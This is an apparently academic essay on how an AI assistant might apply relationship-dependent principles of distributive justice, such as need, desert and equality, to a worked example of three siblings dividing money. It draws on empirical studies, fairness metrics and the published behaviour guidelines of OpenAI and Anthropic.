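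If a model gave the same answers as people in every version of this test, it would resemble the people in the sample, but its divisions would not necessarily be just. Gilgen's respondents, for example, gave smaller shares to friends with Arabic names, and a model that matched them perfectly would do the same. The veil-of-ignorance experiments also record what people choose, so they can't show that a division is just either.

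Whether the models did well in the kidney study depends on the standard used to judge them. Most failed if the goal is to match human answers, but most did better than most of the people if sick people should have equal chances whatever they did in the past. Hosseini and colleagues say they describe the difference without endorsing either side. Lukk similarly scores models on how closely they follow human views of who deserves help, but leaves open whether models should follow those views.

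Matching answers may not show that a model uses the same principle as people. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 further on the human judgements, its agreement with people rose on questions about whether a share was acceptable. This was because it now answered yes every time, the most common human answer, and no longer distinguished fair shares from unfair ones.

People also disagree with one another, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to match them completely. If 75 per cent of people accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches only those people. A model that accepted it 75 per cent of the time would reproduce the spread of opinion but give different advice to users in identical situations.

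People may not want a machine to divide things the way they do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined what people consider appropriate when a language model plays dictator and ultimatum games for them. In the dictator game, they tended to rate a split as less appropriate when a language model made it than when a person did.

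## Turning relationships into rules a machine can apply

To make an AI system follow Miller's pairings, its developers would have to turn principles such as "siblings divide by need" into inputs that someone can measure and rules that a computer can apply. Kuppler and colleagues write distribution rules in a common form: give amount R of a resource to person X if and only if X has attribute Y. Under a rule of need, Y is having less than some threshold, and under a rule of desert, it is whatever makes X deserving. A contextualist system has to identify the relationship between the people involved before it can use such a rule, because the relationship determines which attribute counts.

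Psychologists have measured what people expect from different relationships, and computer scientists have formalised some of the rules that institutions use to share scarce goods. A developer could use both, but much of this work contains no principle for distribution.

### What people expect from a relationship

The Relational Norms model describes a relationship by how far people think it should serve each of four functions. In the model's original version, care means helping someone because they need help, without expecting repayment. Reciprocity coordinates people of equal standing, hierarchy coordinates people of unequal standing, and mating covers sexual partnership. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (2021), Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues asked 423 people in the United States to rate 20 relationships on these functions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Housemates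 scored 87 for reciprocity but 25 for care. A boss and an employee scored 85 for hierarchy, 29 for reciprocity and 8 for care. Romantic partners scored above 80 for care, reciprocity and mating.

The researchers then asked 1,320 other people how wrong certain actions, such as walking away from someone who is crying, would be in one of ten relationships. The first group's ratings predicted these judgements better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. So an AI system should probably classify relationships by what people expect of one another rather than by whether they are related by blood. Everyday labels such as "neighbour" can mislead too. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, point out that neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after one another without keeping accounts, while neighbours in a city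 apartment block may expect much less care and deal with one another more like traders.

The 2021 results were weakest for reciprocity, the function that matters most for dividing things between business partners. Pairs of relationships that differed more in expected care also differed more in how people judged uncaring acts, with a correlation of 0.50. For reciprocity the correlation was −0.10 and not significant. Earp and colleagues suspect that their definition of reciprocity combined two practices, keeping track of who owes what and responding to each other's needs. A contextualist system would have to distinguish them, because the first fits dividing things by desert and the second fits dividing them by need. The 2025 version of the model replaces reciprocity with transaction, which means giving benefits in the expectation of a comparable return.

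Even with this change, the model yields norms of conduct, not a distributive principle. A norm of care gives Ana a reason to help Cleo without expecting repayment, but it doesn't determine whether Cleo should get 400 or 500 of the 900 units. A norm of transaction is closer to desert, but it doesn't specify how to measure what each partner contributed. None of the four functions corresponds to equality between citizens. The model also describes only pairs of people. If Ana and Ben are siblings and Cleo is Ben's business partner, it provides a profile for each pair but no way to combine the profiles into one division.

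Earp and colleagues accept this limit, calling the model descriptive and "not itself a prescriptive ethical theory". To get from what people expect in a relationship to what each person should receive, a developer needs a separate argument, such as Miller's claim that solidaristic communities should distribute according to need.

### When one of the parties is an AI

The 2025 paper applies the model to AI systems that take on human roles, such as tutor or companion. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 US adults to find out whether people's expectations of human relationships carry over to relationships with AI. Participants imagined the world in ten years and rated seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners,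 and close friends. Some read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI.

Participants often resisted norms of care and mating when one party was an AI. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the AI was the teacher and the human the student. Some expectations hardly changed when an AI replaced one of the people. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions of answers) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners and 0.08 for romance between teacher and student, which participants rejected with or without an AI. Neither difference was significant.

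The survey concerns how a person and an AI system should treat each other, so it contains no principle for dividing 900 units among three people. Its finding about authority may still matter for design, because people who want a student to have as much authority as an AI teacher would probably prefer an assistant that proposes a division to one that imposes it, though the survey did not ask them. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) presents such surveys as preparation for ethics. Once researchers know which norms people apply to AI, they can ask whether people should apply them.

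### Rules that institutions already use

The political theorist Jon Elster used "local justice" to mean the ways institutions share out scarce goods and burdens. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, turns three of Elster's principles into formulas. Each assumes that a single number, w, represents how well off a person is. An institution can help the person with the lowest w before receiving help, the person who will have the highest w after receiving it, or the person whose w will rise the most.

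Suppose a clinic has one place on a treatment programme, and these are the scores for three patients.

| Patient | w without the place | w with the place | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Cleo | 10 | 25 | 15 |

Cleo gets the place if the clinic chooses whoever is worst off beforehand, as most homelessness services in the United States try to do. Ana gets it if the clinic chooses whoever will be best off afterwards, as some selective schools do. Ben gets it if the clinic chooses whoever will improve the most, as army doctors do when they leave aside both the lightly wounded and those they cannot save.

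Unlike the Relational Norms model, these are distributive principles, and a computer could apply them directly to a table of scores. Only the first resembles one of Miller's principles, need. Choosing the person who will do best rewards talent or health instead of past contribution, and choosing the greatest increase is a principle of efficiency. None of the formulas takes the relationship between the recipients as an input, since in Elster's account each institution adopts a principle for the good it allocates.

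Relationships can still affect which formula an institution adopts. Das notes that transplant services commonly put the sickest patients first, even though operating earlier on healthier patients might produce better results overall. If they didn't, people would feel that society could abandon them, which would damage social cohesion. A contextualist could treat this as a reason based on citizenship, although it supports distribution by need, whereas Miller pairs citizenship with equality.

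### Fairness metrics for different spheres

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, uses Walzer's idea of separate spheres to argue that a fairness metric (a statistical test of how a system treats different groups) suited to one context may be wrong in another. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in one group and 30 in the other are qualified. A system that interviews every qualified person and nobody else gives qualified people in both groups the same chance, but it fails a test of equal impact because it interviews more people from one group. To pass that test with the same 80 interviews, it would have to interview 40 people from each group, turning away ten qualified people and interviewing ten unqualified ones.

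Binns suggests that equal chances for the qualified may suit job interviews and insurance, where people accept that some will do better than others. Equal impact across groups might be right at airport security, even if the groups differ in risk, because searching one group more than another harms people's sense of solidarity. Everyone should get a vote, since even a test open to all citizens would exclude those who failed it.

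Such a metric limits how a system may treat groups, but does not determine what Ana, Ben or Cleo should receive from money they earned together. It could be more useful for testing a relational system over many cases, since comparing error rates would show whether the system recognises informal household businesses less reliably than registered ones.

### A procedure in six steps

A developer could combine these materials with Miller's pairings in a six-step procedure. The table shows the procedure applied to Ana, Ben and Cleo as siblings with no business agreement.

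| Step | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the relationship | Establishes that they are a family whose members support one another |
| 2. Select the principle | Looks up the principle for a solidaristic community, which is need |
| 3. Gather the facts | Asks how much each still needs: 150, 250 and 500 units |
| 4. Compute the shares | Gives Ana 150, Ben 250 and Cleo 500 |
| 5. Check the floor | Confirms that nobody is left below the minimum and that the division violates no outsider's rights |
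| 6. Allow challenge | States its reasons and reopens whichever step someone disputes |

A system that tries to infer the relationship from conversation will often be wrong. Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are They to Each Other?*, tested language models on 607 recorded conversations. From the transcripts alone, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether the speakers knew each other 67.7 per cent of the time. Always answering "familiar" would have scored 72.7 per cent, the share of pairs who did know each other. Among those pairs, the model named the right type of relationship 42.6 per cent of the time, and it recognised only 2 of the 102 family pairs. Making several copies of the model compete raised accuracy to 71.2 per cent on familiarity and 46.0 per cent on relationship type. People who read transcripts from a sample of 50 conversations also found the task hard, naming the right type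 29.6 per cent of the time and often disagreeing with one another.

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 26 models could tell acquaintances from strangers in short clips as accurately as a panel of people. But the strongest models leaned towards answering "stranger", while people's answers were balanced. An error in that direction would hurt Cleo, who gets 500 units only if the system recognises that the three are a family.

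Neither study involved people who wanted advice about money. A user who wants advice can state the relationship, but she may lie about it. If the three are siblings, Ana gains 300 units by persuading the system that they are only business partners. If they are only business partners, Cleo gains 350 by claiming that they are a family. When Ana uses the assistant alone, nobody else is there to correct her. Earp and colleagues also point out that a person who deals with an AI system usually has a commercial relationship with its provider. If Ana is a paying customer, the provider has some reason to keep her happy at Cleo's expense.

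Ana and Cleo may also sincerely disagree, as they do about the family shop. A system can find this out by asking each of them separately, but collecting more answers won't resolve the disagreement.

A system that classifies a relationship correctly will still apply the wrong principle if its table of pairings is wrong. Under Miller's table, parents would divide money among their children by need, but most of Gilgen's Swiss respondents left equal shares. Developers who fill in the table from popular judgements may also copy popular prejudices. Das cites a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on judgements of social worth, in which economic status counted for a lot. A family business also needs a rule about which relationship has priority, and Buckley's three questions about how claims arise don't provide one.

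A system can divide something equally if it knows how many people are involved, but dividing by desert or need also requires knowing how much each person deserves or needs. Kuppler and colleagues note that a system must know how much more one person deserves than another, not only who deserves more. These facts are often private or missing. Binns observes that training data rarely cover people's life experience, circumstances or relationships with one another, all of which can affect what they deserve. Institutions use substitutes, such as the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score that homelessness services have used despite doubts about its validity.

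People also have reason to misreport. Suppose Cleo needs 350 units but claims 500, and the system splits any surplus equally. An honest claim would leave a surplus of 150 and give her 400 units in all. By exaggerating, she gets 500, and Ana and Ben lose 50 each. Das describes research on auditing what people report about themselves, so that they do better by being honest. If an agency audited a quarter of all claims and took back the extra 100 units from anyone it caught, it would also have to impose a penalty of more than 300 units to make people worse off, on average, for lying. A public agency may be able to do that. An assistant that advises a family cannot fine anyone, and Ana and Ben may have no right to see Cleo's medical records.

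The principle of need doesn't determine who gets any surplus left after needs are met, so somebody had to add the rule that siblings split it equally. A different rule would change the shares. Programmers have to add many such rules, and users may never learn about them.

A system that considers only the 900 units cannot determine whether Cleo has savings or insurance that would keep her above the minimum without them. It may also leave Dev out, whose stream the shop has poisoned, because nobody mentioned him. Das raises the wider problem that a series of locally just decisions may add up to a bad result for one group. A man might miss out on housing because others are more vulnerable, on a school place because others are more gifted, and on treatment because others would gain more from it. Each institution could defend its own decision, but none would notice that the others had turned him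 down too.

**Allowing challenge.** The system has to state the relationship, the principle and the facts it relied on, so that people can say which one they dispute. If Ben accepts that they are partners but denies that Ana contributed half, the system only has to recalculate, but it must return to the first step if someone successfully challenges the relationship. This process fails when the person who loses never sees the recommendation, or when Cleo would have to tell her siblings about an illness she wants to keep secret. Whoever gets least may challenge every result if challenges are free, while the poorest may give up if they are expensive.

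### Dividing when the relationship is uncertain

Suppose the system has gathered what evidence it can and gives a probability of 0.5 that Ana, Ben and Cleo should count as a family, 0.4 that they should count as colleagues in an instrumental association and 0.1 that they should count only as fellow citizens. It could act on the most likely relationship and divide by need. It could also average the three divisions, weighted by their probabilities. Cleo would then get

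0.5 × 500 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.1 × 300 = 340.

The same calculation gives Ana 285 and Ben 275.

One way to compare the options is by how far each could leave people short of what they are due. If the system divides the units by need but the three are really colleagues, Ana gets 150 units when she is due 450, a shortfall of 300. The table shows the largest shortfall anyone could suffer across the three possible relationships. The last column adds up everyone's shortfalls in each relationship and averages those totals, weighted by the probability of each relationship.

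| Division | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Largest shortfall | Expected total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 150 | 250 | 500 | 300 | 160 |
| Desert | 450 | 300 | 150 | 350 | 190 |
| Equality | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 160 |
| Weighted average | 285 | 275 | 340 | 165 | 160 |

Averaging has the smallest worst-case shortfall of the four, which favours it if the designer mainly wants to avoid a serious mistake. But it follows no principle and is certain to give the wrong shares, whereas dividing by need has an even chance of being exactly right. The size of a shortfall may also be a poor measure of harm. If Cleo needs all 500 units for an operation, 340 may be no more use to her than 150.

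Averaging also doesn't make the largest possible shortfall as small as it could be. Giving Ana about 333 units, Ben 183 and Cleo 383 would ensure that nobody fell short by more than 117. But Ben would then get less than he is due in all three relationships (250 as a brother, 300 otherwise), which nobody could justify to him. If the system also had to give each person at least the smallest amount they might be due, the best division would be 300, 250 and 350, with a largest shortfall of 150.

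The expected total shortfall does not decide between the rules either, because need, equality and averaging all tie at 160. A small change in the probabilities breaks the tie. If the chance of a family rises to 0.51 and the chance of colleagues falls to 0.39, need has the lowest expected shortfall and Cleo gets 500. If the chances are 0.49 and 0.41 instead, equality has the lowest expected shortfall and she gets 300. The models in Guan and colleagues' study recognised families so poorly that a designer should not let 200 units depend on a difference of two percentage points.

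A contextualist should also worry that minimising the largest shortfall, or the expected total shortfall, is itself a rule for dividing things that applies whatever the relationship. It treats 100 units owed to a sister as equivalent to 100 units owed to a business partner, and nothing in Miller's theory supports that comparison. The designer therefore has to use a general principle when it is unclear which relationship's principle applies.

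### Asking the people involved

If the system asks about the relationship and gets a true answer, nobody falls short. Even unreliable answers can be better than a guess. The worst error, confusing a family with colleagues, leaves people short by 350 units in total. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expected total shortfall is therefore at most 35 units, compared with 160 for the best guess. By this measure, asking is better than guessing as long as less than about 45 per cent of answers are wrong.

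The comparison assumes that people's errors don't depend on their interests, which is false when people lie. Asking all three siblings helps because Ana does best if they are treated as colleagues and worst if they are treated as a family, while the reverse is true for Cleo. If both give the same false description, one of them is lying against her own interest. Ben's answer is especially useful because he has only 50 units at stake. Agreement is weaker evidence if one sibling is afraid of another, which a system may be unable to detect.

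Asking people about their relationship can do harm, because a hint of trade can change how they see it, as in Gilgen's example of paying people to give blood. Siblings who had never thought about who owes what might start to do so after an assistant asks whether they keep track.

When the answers conflict, an assistant that only advises can leave the choice to Ana, Ben and Cleo. A system that must pay out money could start with the amounts that nobody disputes. Whatever the relationship, Ana is due at least 150 units, Ben at least 250 and Cleo at least 150. The system can pay those 550 units at once and hold back the other 350 until the three agree or someone with authority decides. This works only if the delay does no harm. If Cleo needs her operation this week, the system may have to pay for it first to meet the floor.

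### Whether relationships are too vague

Critics can reply that "solidaristic community" is too vague to code. Families differ in how much their members support one another, and there is no exact point at which that support makes them a community. A single standard seems to avoid this difficulty because the system would not have to classify the relationship.

Applying a principle still requires measurements that people dispute. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) distinguishes equal treatment from equal results, so even equality, which looks the simplest, can be applied in two ways. Suppose 900 units are to be divided among Ana, who already has 400 units of savings, Ben, who has 300, and Cleo, who has 200. Equal treatment gives them 300 each. Equal results require each to end up with 600, so they must receive 200, 300 and 400. The paper describes a real choice of this kind by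 ARMMAN, an organisation that can make only a limited number of weekly calls to mothers in its health programme. ARMMAN gives priority to mothers who have been less engaged, rather than sharing the calls out proportionally, because it aims to make engagement equal across groups.

Other standards need further choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) writes several patterns of justice as mathematical constraints on an algorithm. One gives extra weight to the welfare of the worst-off group and another requires everyone to reach a minimum, so someone has to choose the weight or the threshold. Such choices remain even when one starts from a famous theory. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) examines Buijsman's attempt to select statistical fairness metrics using Rawls's two principles of justice, and notes that he defends this starting point only by appeal to Rawls's influence.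 The argument relies mainly on the second principle, because the first applies less to systems that help with hiring or set insurance premiums. Even then, the choice of metric depends on the context.

This reply shows that applying a single standard takes judgement too, but a contextualist system requires more of it. It has to measure need in families and contribution in firms, and also decide which kind of group it is dealing with. If it gets the relationship right in 90 per cent of cases and the facts right in 90 per cent, and the errors are independent, it gets both right in 81 per cent. A system that always divided by need would only have to get the facts right.

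That calculation counts a division by need as correct even among business partners. If Miller is right, a system that always divides by need gives Ana 150 units when she is due 450, however accurately it measures needs. If he is wrong, classifying the relationship only adds errors. Vagueness alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two approaches, though it affects where a relational system could work. Courts already decide whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor by weighing a list of facts, with evidence from both sides and a right of appeal. A system for dividing bonuses within a registered firm could rely on contracts and payroll records. An assistant that hears about a family shop from one sibling has neither records nor other witnesses, so its classification deserves much less trust.

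## Who sets the rules when communities disagree

Suppose an assistant knows that Ana, Ben and Cleo are close siblings, and that by custom in their community a daughter inherits half as much as a son. Their father has died without a will and left 900 units of money. The custom gives Ben 450 units and each of his sisters 225. Ana accepts this, but Cleo thinks she should get as much as her brother, which would mean 300 units each. Ben, who is handling the estate, asks the assistant how to divide it.

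Ben and Cleo agree on their relationship but disagree about what it requires, just as two communities might agree that someone is an employer but disagree about whether he owes extra pay to a worker with children. Miller's pairings, taken strictly, conflict with both positions, because they require siblings everywhere to divide by need. On Walzer's view, the answer depends on what an inheritance means to people in this community. The assistant can't follow both views, so somebody has to choose which one it follows.

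### Three arrangements

A developer could write one set of rules and apply it wherever people use the assistant, or let each community write its own. A third option is a common set of minimum rules, to which each community could add its own.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What may vary between communities | How Cleo can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | The developer | The results, but not the rules | Complain to the developer |
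| Community rules | Whoever speaks for the community | Everything, including the principle | Persuade the community, or leave it |
| Common floor with local rules | A developer, legislature or international body sets the floor, and communities decide the rest | Whatever the floor leaves open | Challenge the rule locally, or appeal to the floor |

One set of rules can contain several principles. For example, a developer could train an assistant to follow all three of Miller's pairings in every country.

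Cleo can object only if she knows about the advice, and she may not, because Ben is the one using the assistant. If only users can object, she has no remedy even if she does know. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) analyses such cases with a framework from economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). An AI system may have many principals, including people who never use it but are affected by its results, and it can serve some of them at the expense of others. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected are the least able to get the system corrected. LaCroix therefore thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost".

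### The appropriateness framework

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue against looking for one ethics for all AI systems. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they present the views as their own. They think much alignment work relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and no bias or coercion, would agree on one ethics. One of their main examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to align AI with what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up closer together. On that approach, at least one of Ben and Cleo is making a mistake that ideal reflection would correct.

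Leibo and colleagues treat the axiom as optional, much as geometers can replace Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry. They also doubt that it is true, because many disagreements persist even when people have education, information and time to think. Cultures also disagree about what is fair. Some favour equal shares, while others favour distribution by need, effort or inherited rank. People also learn norms without learning what each one is for. A community may punish people for breaking arbitrary rules just as it does for breaking rules that cooperation depends on, so its members can't easily tell which rules are essential.

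They think that if people are not going to come to agree, it is more useful to ask "How can we live together?" They compare society to a legislature, whose members follow its procedures while disagreeing about most of what they debate. An AI system should likewise behave appropriately, meaning it should follow the norms of the setting where people use it. They propose four design principles.

Contextual grounding gives the system information about its setting, such as the region, local practices and people's social roles. Without it, designers have to choose bland defaults that suit the least forgiving setting. Community customisation lets communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits of the wider society. Under continual adaptation, the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after release, so its advice to Ben would change if the community came to favour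 equal shares. Polycentric governance divides authority over the system among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

The company that supplies the underlying model could keep basic safety guardrails in place while other developers adapt it, so the proposal is closer to a shared minimum standard than to community rules alone. Leibo and colleagues regard these shared rules, even the condemnation of war crimes, as things people have constructed rather than timeless truths, and defend them because they help different groups live together.

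Their argument works better against Yudkowsky than against Gabriel and Keeling, who propose fair processes for people who continue to disagree. It is also a problem for community customisation, because if disagreement persists between communities, it probably persists within them too. Cleo's community may have no single norm about inheritance to give the assistant.

Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists. They say that norms vary, but that researchers can still rigorously study how people learn norms, adapt them and resolve conflicts. This is a fair defence of their method, but Cleo objects to the norm itself. Leibo and colleagues mainly aim to prevent conflicts that destabilise society, and they acknowledge that people often obey rules they reject, out of coercion, self-interest or habit. If Cleo gives in for one of these reasons, no open conflict remains to manage. They need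 some further standard to explain why that outcome is worse than her agreeing freely, as Ana does.

### A baseline found through dialogue

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks a global ethics is worth pursuing despite cultural differences. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), he finds that human rights, the usual starting point, are an incomplete basis for it. Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, people interpret the same rights differently, and cultures that emphasise the community may give individual rights less weight. He is also wary of relying on dignity, which people have used both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

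He proposes that people from different cultures find a shared baseline through dialogue, and that each culture then interpret and apply it in its own way. The baseline could include human rights and other values. He also adopts John Dewey's idea that ethics is experimental, so people would keep revising the baseline as they learned more about AI. In this version of the common floor, how people choose the floor matters as much as what they put in it.

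For Cleo, the result depends on who takes part. The baseline may allow the custom if officials and religious leaders speak for her community, but it may not if daughters take part as well. Coeckelbergh wants inclusive processes and resources for underrepresented groups, though he doubts that much will come of them while nationalism is strong. More pragmatically, he suggests that states could accept a few minimal rules for AI because all of them would be worse off without any. That might produce rules about war or security, but states have much less reason to bargain over how families divide estates.

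Coeckelbergh calls his vision relational, meaning that an ethics of AI should recognise how far people depend on one another and on the rest of nature. He doesn't mean that the right principle varies with how recipients are related. One of his examples is the Whanganui River, which has legal personhood because the Māori see all life as interconnected. On such a view, the stream that the siblings' shop poisoned might have a claim separate from Dev's. This adds possible claimants but doesn't determine how much any of them should get.

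### Who speaks for a community

*Beyond Preference Aggregation* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) criticises attempts to align AI with one set of human values, but also some "pluriversal" alternatives, which recognise many value systems. Those alternatives can treat "Indigenous communities" or "Western societies" as if each had one fixed set of preferences, which hides differences of class, gender and language within a group. For example, a well-paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator may live in the same country and have very different experiences of AI. An assistant that simply looked up what Cleo's community believes would likewise ignore differences between her and its other members.

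Their own proposal, relational pluriversal alignment, has three commitments. People most exposed to harm from AI should have a meaningful say in what it does. Designers should consider a person's actual position, such as her working conditions or her dependence on a platform, rather than a demographic label. Alignment should draw on solidarity between people in different places who face the same risks, rather than on a sum of each group's preferences.

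Zhang and Lu developed these ideas mainly for harms from building and using AI systems, such as the strain on contractors in Kenya who review disturbing material, sometimes for less than $2 an hour. The ideas are harder to apply to the inheritance than they seem, because Ben has more money at stake than Cleo. If the family switched from the custom to equal shares, he would lose 150 units and she would gain only 75. The better reason to give Cleo a say is that Ben controls both the estate and the conversation with the assistant. Zhang and Lu describe their approach as a critical lens more than a blueprint, and it doesn't settle how much weight her objection should have.

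### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI updated its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new edition has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

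Fairness is not one of the five, and none of them is a distributive principle. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that an earlier revision changed the wording of OpenAI's rule from encouraging fairness to upholding it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as a reason for publishing rules, because people need to understand why AI treats them as it does before they can question it. Publishing the rules would help Cleo if she dealt with the assistant herself, but it doesn't determine how much of the estate she should get.

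OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. The new edition of the Model Spec has a principle about following relevant social norms, and Infobae reports that OpenAI wants the style of answers to suit each user's language and culture. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override some principles but not those at the highest level, and that OpenAI left its red lines unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) introduces those red lines by calling human safety and human rights "paramount".

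The Model Spec is therefore closest to a common floor with local rules above it, but OpenAI's customers set the local rules. A community can bring its norms into the system only through a business that builds them into a product or through users who ask for them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the text is in the public domain, so a community may rewrite it, but doing so doesn't change how OpenAI's own models behave.

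OpenAI also consulted the public in a survey described in *Collective alignment* (2025). More than 1,000 people worldwide took part and largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. If they were spread evenly across about 190 countries, there would be five or six from each, too few to reveal a disagreement like the one between Ana and Cleo.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is also closest to a common floor with local rules, although more depends on the model's judgement. The January 2026 version lets businesses and users adjust Claude's defaults within limits that Anthropic sets, and applies a few absolute prohibitions to everyone. Anthropic also wants Claude to act in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept, a standard that resembles Scanlon's. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with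 the Model Spec's rules of action. Good character may help a model in a case that no rule covers, but Cleo could more easily show that an assistant had broken a rule than that it had judged badly.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

### Answering Ben's question

| Rule the assistant follows | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
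|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules, with equal shares for siblings | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| One set of rules, with need as the principle for siblings | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| Community rules, with the custom | 225 | 450 | 225 |
| Floor that covers essential treatment, then the custom | 225 | 375 | 300 |
| Floor that forbids unequal shares based on sex | 300 | 300 | 300 |

With one set of rules, the assistant would give Ben the same recommendation in any country. It could explain the custom to him but would not recommend following it. Cleo gains whether the developer chose equality or need, though much more with need.

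If the assistant followed community rules, it would recommend the custom. If Cleo objected, it could tell her how the community settles such complaints, perhaps by naming the elders who hear them. It would have nothing more to offer her if the community rejected her complaint or had no such process.

With a common floor, the answer depends on what the floor contains. Suppose it guarantees only what people need to avoid serious harm, and Cleo's essential treatment costs 300 units, as it did in the family shop. The custom leaves her 75 units short. Under the table's assumptions, Ben makes up the difference because he inherits the most. If the floor also forbids unequal treatment of men and women, it rules out the custom, and the siblings get 300 each.

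Under any of these arrangements, the assistant should also tell Ben what the law says, since he may not be free to follow the custom without Cleo's consent. thezvi reports that the new Model Spec puts more emphasis on obeying applicable laws at its highest level. Part of OpenAI's floor therefore varies by country, and obeying the law would not help Cleo where the law itself gives daughters half a son's share.

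An assistant that followed the Model Spec would probably calculate the customary shares if Ben explicitly asked for them. If he asked only for a fair division, it should be more careful. Infobae reports that users may request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one just from what it thinks they would like to hear. It may use priorities that a user mentioned earlier if it states its assumptions and lets the user correct them. So even if the assistant remembered that Ben's family follows the custom, it should not apply it without telling him. It could show him both divisions and say that his sisters disagree about which is right. Cleo could get the same assistant's help in arguing for equal shares, but only if she knew that the division was open to dispute.

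### Whether local rules entrench the powerful

Critics of local rules can point out that whoever tells the assistant what the custom is often benefits from it. Continual adaptation could make this worse. Suppose sons handle 90 of every 100 estates and rate the advice they receive. Most ratings then come from people who gain from the custom, and the assistant learns to recommend it even if most women in the community reject it. Families who had begun to share equally might go back to the custom because an apparently neutral system recommends it. Zhang and Lu warn of this effect in other areas, such as credit scoring, where systems trained on unequal arrangements reproduce them in results that look objective.

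The best reply is that a single developer that sets the rules for every family in the world has far more power than one community's elders, and Leibo and colleagues think the main danger is any one group gaining overwhelming power. Cleo may also have a better chance of persuading her relatives than of persuading a developer abroad. With polycentric governance, she could go to a court or a regulator if her relatives refused to listen.

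This reply is convincing only if those other authorities are independent of her relatives and willing to hear her. Leibo and colleagues themselves mention desegregation in the United States after *Brown v. Board of Education* as a case where people obeyed a law they disliked because the state enforced it. Local rules supported segregation, and the people it harmed had little power to change them locally. A defender of local rules therefore has reason to accept at least some minimum procedural protections. Cleo should be able to find out what the assistant recommended and why, and to take the dispute to someone who doesn't gain from the custom. This would prevent others from deciding the matter without her, while still letting the community set the shares.

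### Whether common rules impose one culture's values

Leibo and colleagues argue that principles that look neutral carry assumptions from their writers' culture. Equal shares for siblings may seem neutral, but someone who applies that rule can misjudge a custom by considering only part of it. Suppose the custom also requires a son to support his widowed mother, which will cost Ben 225 units. Under the custom, he keeps 225 after supporting her, the same as each of his sisters. With equal shares, he would keep only 75 and each sister would keep 300.

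A supporter of common rules can accept this, because Ben's duty is a fact that can matter under a principle of equality. The assistant would have to ask whether the duty exists and whether Ben will carry it out. If their mother has enough to live on, or Ben does not intend to help her, this defence of his larger share fails. Contextual grounding is therefore useful even to someone who rejects community rules.

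Even when the assistant has all the facts, common rules can impose foreign values. A company in one country may have no standing to tell families in another how to regard sons and daughters. But Cleo also belongs to the community, so her objection comes from within it, and an assistant that treats the custom as the community's view sides with Ben against her.

Another argument for starting from equal shares is that people who believe in the custom can still follow it. Ana could give Ben 75 of her 300 units, leaving her with 225, Ben with 375 and Cleo with 300. If Cleo did the same, all three would have their customary shares. If the shares started at the customary amounts, Cleo could reach 300 only if someone else agreed to give her more.

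Defenders of the custom can reply that requiring the sisters' agreement would turn Ben's larger share from a son's right into a gift from his sisters. The sisters might also come under pressure to give it. Nor is the argument culturally neutral, since it gives great weight to individual choice, and Coeckelbergh notes that some cultures give more weight to the community. Even so, someone who rejects the argument has to explain to Cleo why her share may be smaller without her agreement, when Ana agreed to a smaller share. The assistant can at least suggest that Ben ask Cleo before he follows the custom.
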